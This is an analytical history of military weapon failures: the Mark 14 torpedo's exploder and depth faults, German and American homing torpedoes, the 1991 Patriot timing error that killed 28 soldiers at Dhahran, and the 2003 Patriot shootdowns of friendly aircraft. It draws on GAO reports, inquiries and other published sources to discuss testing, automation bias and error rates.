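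In 1939 Newport reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The bureau ordered changes, but they were inadequate. Secrecy made matters worse, because until the summer of 1941 the fleet had only a dummy version without the magnetic feature. Crews were already firing practice torpedoes under ships, and if they had used the real exploder, each shot would also have tested it.

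In combat, an early explosion was hard to tell from a hit because both looked, through a periscope, like a column of water beside the ship. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's analysis of combat reports put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack lightly damaged only one carrier.

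The Americans learned from decoded Japanese radio messages, rather than from an experiment like the net test, that torpedoes were exploding before they reached their targets. Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, took these messages and his captains' reports to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet. On 24 June 1943, Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature switched off. Sargo's captain had got into trouble for switching it off on his own initiative 18 months earlier.

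The order withdrew the exploder without fixing it. The bureau had offered redesigned parts and complicated instructions for different latitudes, but the crews no longer trusted the device. The order did not cover the submarines in Australia, whose new commander, Ralph Christie, had helped develop the exploder. He kept it in use until his superior overruled him around the end of 1943. He wrote "We are licked" in his diary, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which partly defends the bureau.

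### Duds on square hits

With the magnetic feature off, the Mark 14 relied on its contact exploder. The exploder's firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel, so a sudden stop pressed the pin mechanism sideways against its guides. The same design had worked in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46.3 knots, which almost doubled the force of a square hit ((46.3/33.5)² ≈ 1.9). This force bent the guides, and the pin jammed or missed the cap it was supposed to strike. A glancing hit put less force on the guides, so it was more likely to set off the torpedo than a well-aimed square hit.

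The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport had noticed part of the problem in the late 1930s and had fitted a stronger spring. Torpedo speeds then rose again, and nobody fired the faster torpedo at a hard target to check whether the spring was still strong enough.

Captains had reported duds almost since the start of the war. The clearest case came on 24 July 1943, when the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The first few crippled it. The captain, Dan Daspit, then had time to fire the rest one by one, most of them from directly abeam, as his training recommended. Torpedo after torpedo hit the ship and failed to explode. He took his one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found nothing wrong with it.

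Lockwood's staff turned to experiments again. On 31 August a submarine fired three live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. The third did not explode. A diver attached a line to it, and the crew raised it, took it apart and found the bent guides. The staff also dropped warheads from 90 feet onto steel plates, with the exploders fitted but the explosive replaced by sand. The warheads landed at about 45 knots, close to the speed of the torpedo. When they hit the plates squarely, seven out of ten exploders failed.

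Crews could reduce the number of duds immediately by aiming for glancing hits. Workshops at Pearl Harbor then made a lighter firing mechanism from aluminium. The first torpedoes with it went to sea in September 1943, about two months after Tinosa's attack and about 21 months after the United States entered the war. The bureau had reached the same diagnosis in its own tests, firing at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. It adopted the lighter mechanism and added a stronger spring.

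### How one fault hid another

A torpedo that passed ten feet under a ship did not test the contact exploder, which fired only on impact. In early 1942 the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance also advised crews to set torpedoes with magnetic exploders to run ten feet below the keel. Because the torpedoes ran ten feet deeper than set, they passed 20 feet below it, often too far away for the exploder to react. The depth error alone seemed enough to explain these failures.

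Some errors also cancelled each other out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run underneath by mistake and explode there magnetically, and the captain would report a successful attack. Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, they approached the hull from the side, and more of them exploded before reaching it. Switching off the magnetic trigger stopped these early explosions, and it then became obvious that some torpedoes were failing to explode at all.

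Correcting one fault could make another look worse. In an invented example, a crew aims 100 torpedoes perfectly, but 60 run under the target. Of the other 40, four explode early and 36 hit, and half of those hits, 18, are duds. After someone corrects the depth, 10 of 100 torpedoes explode early and 90 hit, and 45 of those hits are duds. The repair has worked and the contact exploder has not changed, but the crew sees two and a half times as many duds.

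Because the faults were found one after another, all five steps of a wartime repair had to be done three times, and each repair seemed to fall short. This gave the crews less reason to trust the next one.

### Why the bureau blamed the crews

After the first complaints, the bureau sent a torpedo expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker, to the Pacific in January 1942. An officer who was there recalled that Walker interrupted the preparation of a torpedo and put its gyroscope in backwards, which could have sent the torpedo off course. The officer corrected the mistake. Walker found no fault in the crew's procedures, but his report blamed the crews. According to Cox, the navy removed a number of captains for supposed incompetence or timidity. Some may have deserved removal, but faulty torpedoes had made their records worse.

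The bureau had some reason for doubt. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others in the same area reported fewer than 10 per cent. About 40 per cent of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a ship's speed or see the result of a shot. In mid-1943 the fleet's own submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots, though that figure was badly wrong.

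Some captains distrusted the magnetic exploder and secretly switched it off, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used extra torpedoes. Their reports made the evidence about the exploder worse, because anyone who studied them would have credited it with attacks in which it played no part.

Because Newport had a monopoly, the people who judged complaints about the torpedo had also designed and tested it. Milford argues that isolation and secrecy kept out engineers who might have asked hard questions. *Damn the torpedoes*, a 2017 study from Montana State University, goes further and concludes that official denial was inevitable. It draws partly on Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

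The bureau's handling of other faults makes it hard to accept that the failures were inevitable. In January 1942 it told the fleet that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet too deep. It had not yet found the cause, but crews could correct for the error by adjusting the depth setting, and they did. The bureau also acted promptly on the contact exploder once the evidence was clear. Its chief, William Blandy, later rebuked Newport because nobody there or in the bureau seemed to have questioned the lack of realistic tests. He ordered that no new torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

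German torpedoes, like American ones, had faults in their depth control, magnetic exploders and contact exploders, and the German shore staff reacted in much the same way as the US Navy's. The German navy court-martialled and punished four senior officers. Britain, whose magnetic exploder also failed, quickly went back to contact exploders.

### Fido and the T5

While engineers at Newport were arguing about the Mark 14, other American engineers built the Mark 24, or "Fido", a small torpedo that could steer itself to a target. Aircraft dropped it near submerged submarines, and four underwater microphones around its body picked up propeller noise. The body blocked some of the sound from reaching the microphones on the far side, so a submarine to the left sounded louder on the left. A circuit compared the sound on the left and right, and above and below, and turned the rudders to steer the torpedo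 towards the louder side.

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) calls the Fido torpedo the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions. It is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, as the HARM missile is, because the aircrew chose which submarine to attack. But Fido homed in on propeller noise and could not distinguish one vessel's propeller from another's.

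To keep Fido from attacking surface ships, the designers added a device that stopped it from homing at depths shallower than about 40 feet. Allied aircraft also did not drop homing torpedoes while working with friendly ships. Even so, a homing torpedo once chased the British aircraft carrier *Biter*, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*.

Fido sank its first submarine on 14 May 1943, 17 months after the first planning meeting, and had sunk 37 by the end of the war. Harvard University and Bell Telephone Laboratories had built competing versions while sharing what they learned. Bell made 192 test runs in water between April and October 1942, and Harvard made a similar number. Harvard later tested torpedoes from the production line by dropping them from aircraft, as crews would in combat. Newport had never done the equivalent with the Mark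 14. Newport had designed its torpedo on a peacetime budget during the Depression, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it shows that testing need not delay a weapon much.

German submarines fired the T5 torpedo at convoy escorts, and it homed on the noise of the escorts' propellers. It ran straight for about 400 metres and then turned towards the loudest sound, which could be the submarine that had fired it. Crews had orders to dive to 60 metres after firing from the bow, or to keep completely silent after firing from the stern. Two submarines that disappeared in the winter of 1943–44, U-972 and U-377, may have been sunk by their own T5s, but neither had any survivors who could confirm the cause.

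Diving also prevented captains from seeing what they had hit. In the T5's first large battle, against two Atlantic convoys in September 1943, crews heard explosions and claimed to have sunk about a dozen escorts. They had sunk three and wrecked a fourth. Many T5s had exploded in a ship's wake or at the end of their run. These explosions could sound exactly like hits, so the German command at first overestimated the new weapon. When a Mark 14 failed, by contrast, the crew could usually see that the target was undamaged.

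The Allies responded within about two weeks. By the end of September, all American escorts on the Atlantic crossing had a towed noise-maker, a version of the British Foxer decoy. It trailed several hundred metres behind the ship and was louder than the propellers, so a T5 would circle it until the torpedo ran out of power. The Allies could hardly have designed and fitted the decoys in two weeks, so they must have begun work before the battle. The decoy's noise also interfered with the ship's own sonar. Germany developed an improved torpedo to ignore the decoy, but was still testing it at the surrender in May 1945, about 20 months after the battle. Drone makers face the same kind of contest with enemy countermeasures today.

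### What the delay cost

The Mark 14 gives some support to the view that militaries can fix weapons during a war, because crews and engineers repaired it and it became a good weapon. It sank more than four million tons of Japanese shipping, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes*, and stayed in service until 1980. The corrections were simple: crews changed a depth setting and disconnected a device, and workshops made one part lighter. The official history on ibiblio reports that the torpedo produced better results than British or German ones even before the depth repair, though the Bureau of Ordnance had an interest in that comparison.

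The repairs nevertheless took 21 of the 44 months that the United States fought Japan. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, wartime submariners generally agreed that a reliable torpedo would have shortened the war and saved many American lives. This is plausible because each failed attack left an enemy ship afloat and could reveal the submarine's position. Nobody can say how many lives would have been saved, since better torpedoes would also have changed where both sides sent their ships.

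Most Mark 14 failures left afloat a ship that the crew had meant to sink, whereas 21 months of unintended engagements by an autonomous weapon could harm people or destroy property that its operators never meant to attack.

Even when people were watching, how well they could identify a fault depended on the circumstances. Destroyers used the Mark 15, which had the same exploder as the Mark 14 and much the same faults, but their crews had fewer chances to fire it early in the war, and the confusion of surface battles made it harder to tell a dud from a miss. The navy solved the Mark 15's problems only after submariners had identified them in the Mark 14. Tinosa's failures were convincing because Daspit could fire repeatedly at a stationary ship, keep careful notes and bring a torpedo home.

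Some faults killed the people who could have reported them. On 25 October 1944 a Mark 18, a newer electric torpedo, ran in a circle and sank the submarine that had fired it, Tang. A circling torpedo had also sunk Tullibee that March. Nine men survived from Tang and one from Tullibee, but all ten were prisoners in Japan for the rest of the war and could not tell the navy what had happened. The Mark 14 could also run in a circle, and the navy never completely fixed that fault.

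## Patriot in 1991 and the repair that came a day late

The US Navy took 21 months to correct the Mark 14 torpedo. In the Gulf War of 1991 the US Army worked much faster. Its specialists received evidence of a timing fault in the Patriot air-defence system on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, on 26 February. The evening before, a Patriot unit there had failed to track an Iraqi ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

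The fullest account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), for which auditors examined both the army's explanation and parts of the program. The failure it describes was a missed target rather than an unintended engagement. Patriot could fire on its own, and early in the war soldiers had no part in the decision, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units later switched to a manual mode that left the decision to the operators, but neither mode helps if the computer never shows the crew a target.

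### How Patriot follows a missile

Patriot's radar first searches the whole of its beam. Iraq was firing modified Scuds, a Soviet type of ballistic missile. When the radar detects an object that resembles one, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look:

next position = last position + speed × time elapsed

The computer then sets a "range gate", a zone around the predicted position, and ignores everything outside it. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If not, the computer drops the object as a false alarm.

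A Scud travelled about 2,000 metres a second, so an error of a hundredth of a second in the elapsed time would misplace the gate by 20 metres.

### One tenth in binary

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact form for one tenth, just as decimal notation has none for one third:

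0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer, a 1970s design, stored numbers in registers of only 24 binary digits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that it kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. This made the stored value too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the computer lost roughly 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth it counted. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths:

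3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate.

| Hours since the last start | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The 55-metre shift at eight hours was 20 per cent of the gate, which implies a gate about 275 metres long. At 20 hours the shift would reach 50 per cent, putting the Scud at the gate's edge. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached that level. At 100 hours the shift was five times that limit.

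Other accounts give different distances because they use different Scud speeds. The table implies about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO's text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres.

### A new enemy and longer hours

Engineers had designed Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery (one radar with its control station and launchers) to operate for only a few hours before moving.

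In 1988 the army finished adapting Patriot's software to certain Soviet ballistic missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot still could not engage the Al-Hussein, Iraq's longer-range Scud. Davis's testimony to Congress for GAO, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), gave the Al-Hussein's speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile. The army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week. Batteries then took up permanent positions around airfields, ports and cities, and some ran for days without a break.

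Both changes made the timing error more serious, because the gate's shift grows with the target's speed and with the running time. The error would have moved the gate by about nine metres for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound after four hours of running. The army had chosen the new use, so it could have tested for it by leaving a Patriot on for several days and then giving it a simulated Scud, but it ran an endurance test only after the attack.

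Skeel noticed that the inaccurate time conversion alone doesn't explain the failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer converts both times in the same inaccurate way, the errors almost cancel. Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours of operation. Both converted times are about 0.343 seconds too low, but the difference between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

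According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because programmers adapting Patriot to ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but not in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one and measure a one-second interval as 1.343 seconds.

GAO does not mention this, and Skeel does not identify his sources, but his version explains why such a small rounding error mattered. If he is right, a wartime repair helped create the fault. Short regression tests would probably have missed it, because the gate was only seven metres off an hour after a restart.

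Programmers could also have avoided the problem by starting the clock at a different point. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that tracking a missile does not require the time since the computer started. If the program had counted from the start of the current radar scan, even the crude conversion would have done no harm. He also notes that GAO does not say whether Patriot's specifications ever set a limit on running time.

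### Fifteen days in February

Patriot had no built-in recorder to show how it was performing. The army had portable recorders, but American commanders declined to use them because they feared the devices would shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

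Officials there assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and included a correction in the software they released on 16 February. But they did not use the Israeli data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking altogether, though the sum is short:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was on its way. It did not specify how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. But the Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on army documents, reports that no alert went out. GAO's later account is more specific about the message and probably more reliable, though in both accounts the crews were not told how many hours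 were too many.

According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a seminar paper that cites *Aviation Week*, the software tapes left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day.

The Scud struck at 8:32 p.m. on 25 February. Alpha Battery, which was protecting Dhahran's air base, had been running for about 100 hours, so its crew must have last started it around 21 February, the day of the warning. It had probably been unable to track a Scud since the 22nd. An attack on the 23rd did not reveal the problem. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, one of the two Scuds fired at Dhahran that morning was not on a threatening course, and the other broke up in flight.

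Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, was watching a monitor in a bunker. He saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the base and could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. A Scud covers that distance in less than 20 seconds. The attack killed 28 people and wounded about 100. The dead made up nearly a fifth of the 148 Americans killed in action during the war.

Once the army had the Israeli data, it needed only five days to diagnose the fault, write a correction and release it. The correction took another ten days to reach Dhahran, and if Saǧlam's dates are right, the tapes were still in the United States for the first seven. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime, but that explains the last few days better than the first seven. According to the Seattle Times, another reason was that the technicians considered the timing problem less important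 than other improvements they were making. A report from the Patriot programme office explained that nobody had seen related tracking problems before, but the Americans had refused the recorders that might have shown them some.

The correction at Dhahran took about a day, counted from the first known failure in combat. That failure killed the soldiers in the barracks, so even such a quick repair could not help them.

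### Would a restart have been enough?

Restarting Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. If crews had done this every eight hours, the shift would never have exceeded 55 metres. The Project Office could have sent that instruction as a message soon after 11 February, without waiting for new software or an aircraft to carry it.

Switching off a battery carries a risk. On 16 February a Scud fell into the harbour at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition on a pier, while the Patriot battery there was down for maintenance. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an army history, a Scud flew for about seven minutes, and a satellite warning reached the battery with only a minute or two left. A crew that waited for the warning before restarting the battery might not have finished in time.

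But a battery that spent 90 seconds restarting every eight hours would have had roughly a 1 in 320 chance of being off when a given Scud arrived. A battery that had run for more than 20 hours could not track any Scud. Saǧlam suggests that neighbouring batteries could have taken turns to restart. That would have been harder at Dhahran on 25 February, because the only other battery in range was out of operation.

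So a specific order would very probably have prevented the timing error if the crew had received and followed it. Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the army's staff director, was more cautious in a memo that June, writing that a restart would have "decreased the chance" of the miscalculation.

Army investigators considered the software the most likely cause, but concluded that nobody would ever know for certain why Patriot did not fire. Officers had first given other explanations, including that the Scud had begun to tumble and no longer met the system's criteria for an attack. The computer fault became public only in May, when the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* and other newspapers reported the investigators' findings. GAO's examination of the code makes the software explanation much stronger, but it is weaker evidence than a recording of what Alpha's radar did that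 night would have been.

### The dispute over interceptions

Alpha Battery might not have stopped the Scud even if it had tracked the missile and fired. During the war, officials put Patriot's success rate at 100 per cent. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) describes how the official figure fell to 96 per cent, then 80, 70 and finally 52. The army had high confidence in a kill for only 25 per cent of the warheads Patriot targeted. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent.

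Theodore Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied video of about 25 attempted interceptions and concluded that the Patriot had missed by hundreds of metres or more in all but two to four of them. Peter Zimmerman, of CSIS, replied that a Scud can travel 35 metres between two frames, so video will always show the Patriot exploding too late. That could explain an apparent miss of tens of metres, but hardly one of several hundred. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, argued that the Scuds would have done far more damage if Patriot had not been stopping them. The committee was unconvinced, partly because many of the Scuds the army counted as destroyed had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas.

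Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when a missile exploded close to where the computer had calculated the target should be, whether or not the target was there. These records misled users. Davis found several cases in which operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. German submarine crews had similarly mistaken the explosions of their T5 torpedoes for hits.

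Most of the proposed reasons for the misses do not involve the clock. The Iraqis had weakened the Scud by lengthening it, so it often broke apart on the way down and filled the radar screen with debris. The committee found that of the 158 Patriots launched, at least 45 per cent were fired at debris or false targets. The fuse could also set off a Patriot too far from a warhead to destroy it. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) mentions further problems, including missiles that plunged into the ground soon after launch and a system that sometimes failed to fire when its operators wanted it to.

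With a correct clock, Alpha Battery would have had about an even chance of destroying the warhead by the army's most favourable revised figure, and perhaps one in four by the figure in which the army had high confidence. GAO's 9 per cent counts only the cases with strong evidence, so it is not an estimate of the success rate. A Patriot that failed to destroy the warhead might also have knocked it off course. But the Scud that hit the barracks had also broken up on its way down, so the battery would probably have had to pick out the warhead from the debris.

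## Patriot in 2003 and the precaution that led to a new failure

In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to track an incoming missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three men on board. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. After the Tornado was lost, commanders took a precaution that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later.

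The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles such as the American HARM, which home in on radars. The computer therefore had to distinguish these missiles from aircraft.

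### An automatic mode from another system

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A few wrong shots at that altitude would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower and busier airspace, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another.

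Hawley, the army psychologist who had tested an early Patriot control panel, worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984. The studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The army's first guidance told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. After the war, the army was confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

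In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on how people misuse automation in air defence. The army then reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley recalls that a specialist on the army's later investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The army also had warning of at least one of the faults from its own tests.

### The Tornado

Accounts date the first shootdown to 22, 23 or 24 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, puts it at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March Kuwait time, when it was still 22 March in Greenwich Mean Time. Scharre's date of 24 March is wrong.

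The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The computer identified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. *Machine Failing* reports that operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

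A second system should have caught the mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent the signal and got no answer. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

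The British inquiry gave a narrower explanation for this aircraft, concluding that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. If the crew had known it wasn't working, they could have followed a procedure for flying without IFF. The fault that killed these two men may therefore have been different from the weakness known from exercises.

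The battery also lacked other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power. The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. According to Scharre, the weapon itself was in a semi-autonomous mode, and a person had to approve the shot.

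That person saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined no one.

### What the operator could have checked

Army investigators later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Scharre and Hawley both see automation bias in the crew's decision. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the computer. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Hawley adds that crews qualified by performing rote drills correctly, so they had little practice in questioning what the screen showed.

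But a more sceptical operator would have had little information to work with. The computer and the IFF check seemed to agree, and the battery lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the aircraft. The two checks were not fully separate, because the computer counted the missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had very little time and information to overrule the system.

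The British inquiry thought that if the operator had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. A crew can choose sensibly between waiting and firing only if it knows how often the computer is wrong, and this crew's training had taught it to trust the computer.

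### The F-16

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a HARM at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press. *Machine Failing* dates the incident to 25 March, the day Central Command announced it, and describes the battery as destroyed.

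Patriot did not fire, so this was not an unintended engagement by the system, but its errors affected how friendly forces behaved. Pilots already feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. A weapon that repeatedly threatens friendly aircraft may therefore draw friendly fire before it fires at one.

### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to check each target again before another Patriot fired. Semi-automatic mode would have been too slow against ballistic missiles, so they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone returned it to "ready".

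| | Launchers ready | Launchers on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Fires once a person approves | Holds fire until someone orders "ready" and then approves the shot |
| Automatic mode | Fires unless someone stops it | Holds fire until someone orders "ready", then fires unless someone stops it |

On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003) quotes a military statement that one was lost at about 11:30 p.m. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-written entry, puts the loss at 12:45 the next morning, so some accounts give the later date.

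In Hawley's account, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target on their screens, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missiles hit one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

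The precaution had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. This did not require a broken part or a software bug, and an inspection of the equipment would have found nothing wrong. A short rehearsal with a simulated missile might have revealed the problem if the director had acted as he would in combat. Repeating the Tornado incident would have been a less useful test, because the launchers would have stayed on standby and the precaution would have appeared to work.

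White might also have died without the precaution, which did not create the false target or switch on automatic mode. If the launchers had been ready all along, a battery in that mode would have fired at the same false target, perhaps sooner, unless someone stopped it. The precaution gave commanders a check, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in.

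Central Command's account differed from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command post mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that the command post then ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same investigation as finding that the command post ordered a battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In both, people wrongly believed there was a missile, and the battery fired after one of them gave an order.

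An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the army taught them to do. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

### What nobody has explained

Central Command's summary does not explain why the batteries reported a missile. The leading explanation is interference between Patriot radars. *Machine Failing* describes how radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", false paths that looked like those of ballistic missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) attributes a similar hypothesis to Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had disputed Patriot's reported success in the 1991 Gulf War. John Pike, of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told the magazine that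 the army had never planned to use so many batteries so close together. The United States had sent up to 40 batteries and its allies another 22.

If interference was the cause, testers could not have found the fault with a single battery, however many tests they ran. The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because radars that interfere with each other could easily report the same false missile, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent. Central Command found that each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

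It is also unclear why the missiles hit a real aircraft after the battery fired them at a false target. They were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own radar at the end of its flight. Hawley thinks this radar searched for the supposed ballistic missile, found none and picked up the F/A-18 nearby. Postol objected that a Patriot missile should search only a limited area. He said that in both shootdowns a missile had changed course considerably to reach the aircraft, so he suspected a fault in the homing system as well.

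The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Without knowing them, engineers could not be sure that any one software change would prevent another such shot.

### Two in eleven or two in millions

The two shootdowns were 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that army investigators called "unacceptable". *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three of 12, because it also counts the F-16 incident. The Defense Science Board pointed to the much larger number of encounters between Patriot units and coalition aircraft. The aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft) within reach of some 60 units, which would have made about 2.5 million encounters if each unit had observed each sortie once.

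| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often was a Patriot engagement a mistake? | 2 / 11 | About 1 in 5 or 6 |
| How often did a coalition sortie end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 / 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| How often did an encounter end in a shootdown? | 2 / (60 × 41,000) | About 1 in 1.2 million |

A crew deciding whether to trust its computer needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot weighing the danger of a flight needs the rate per sortie. When Patriot was about to fire, there was a substantial chance that the target was friendly, so checking again was worth some delay. The estimate of that chance is rough because there were only 11 engagements, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

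The first rate depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 100 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been only 2 per cent of engagements, though pilots would have been no safer. The board estimated about 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. With so few real targets, Patriot would have had to fire wrongly on fewer than one sortie in 450,000 for 99 per cent of its shots to be correct.

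The error rate per encounter is useful mainly to testers. By the 3/n rule, they would have needed several million encounters without an error to show that Patriot's error rate was as low as it was in the war. But this rate makes the accidents look harder to foresee than they were. Although the full chain of events was extremely rare, two of its links, poor IFF and the misclassification of aircraft, were common enough that testers found them in exercises and tests before any shootdown. The army did not act on these findings.

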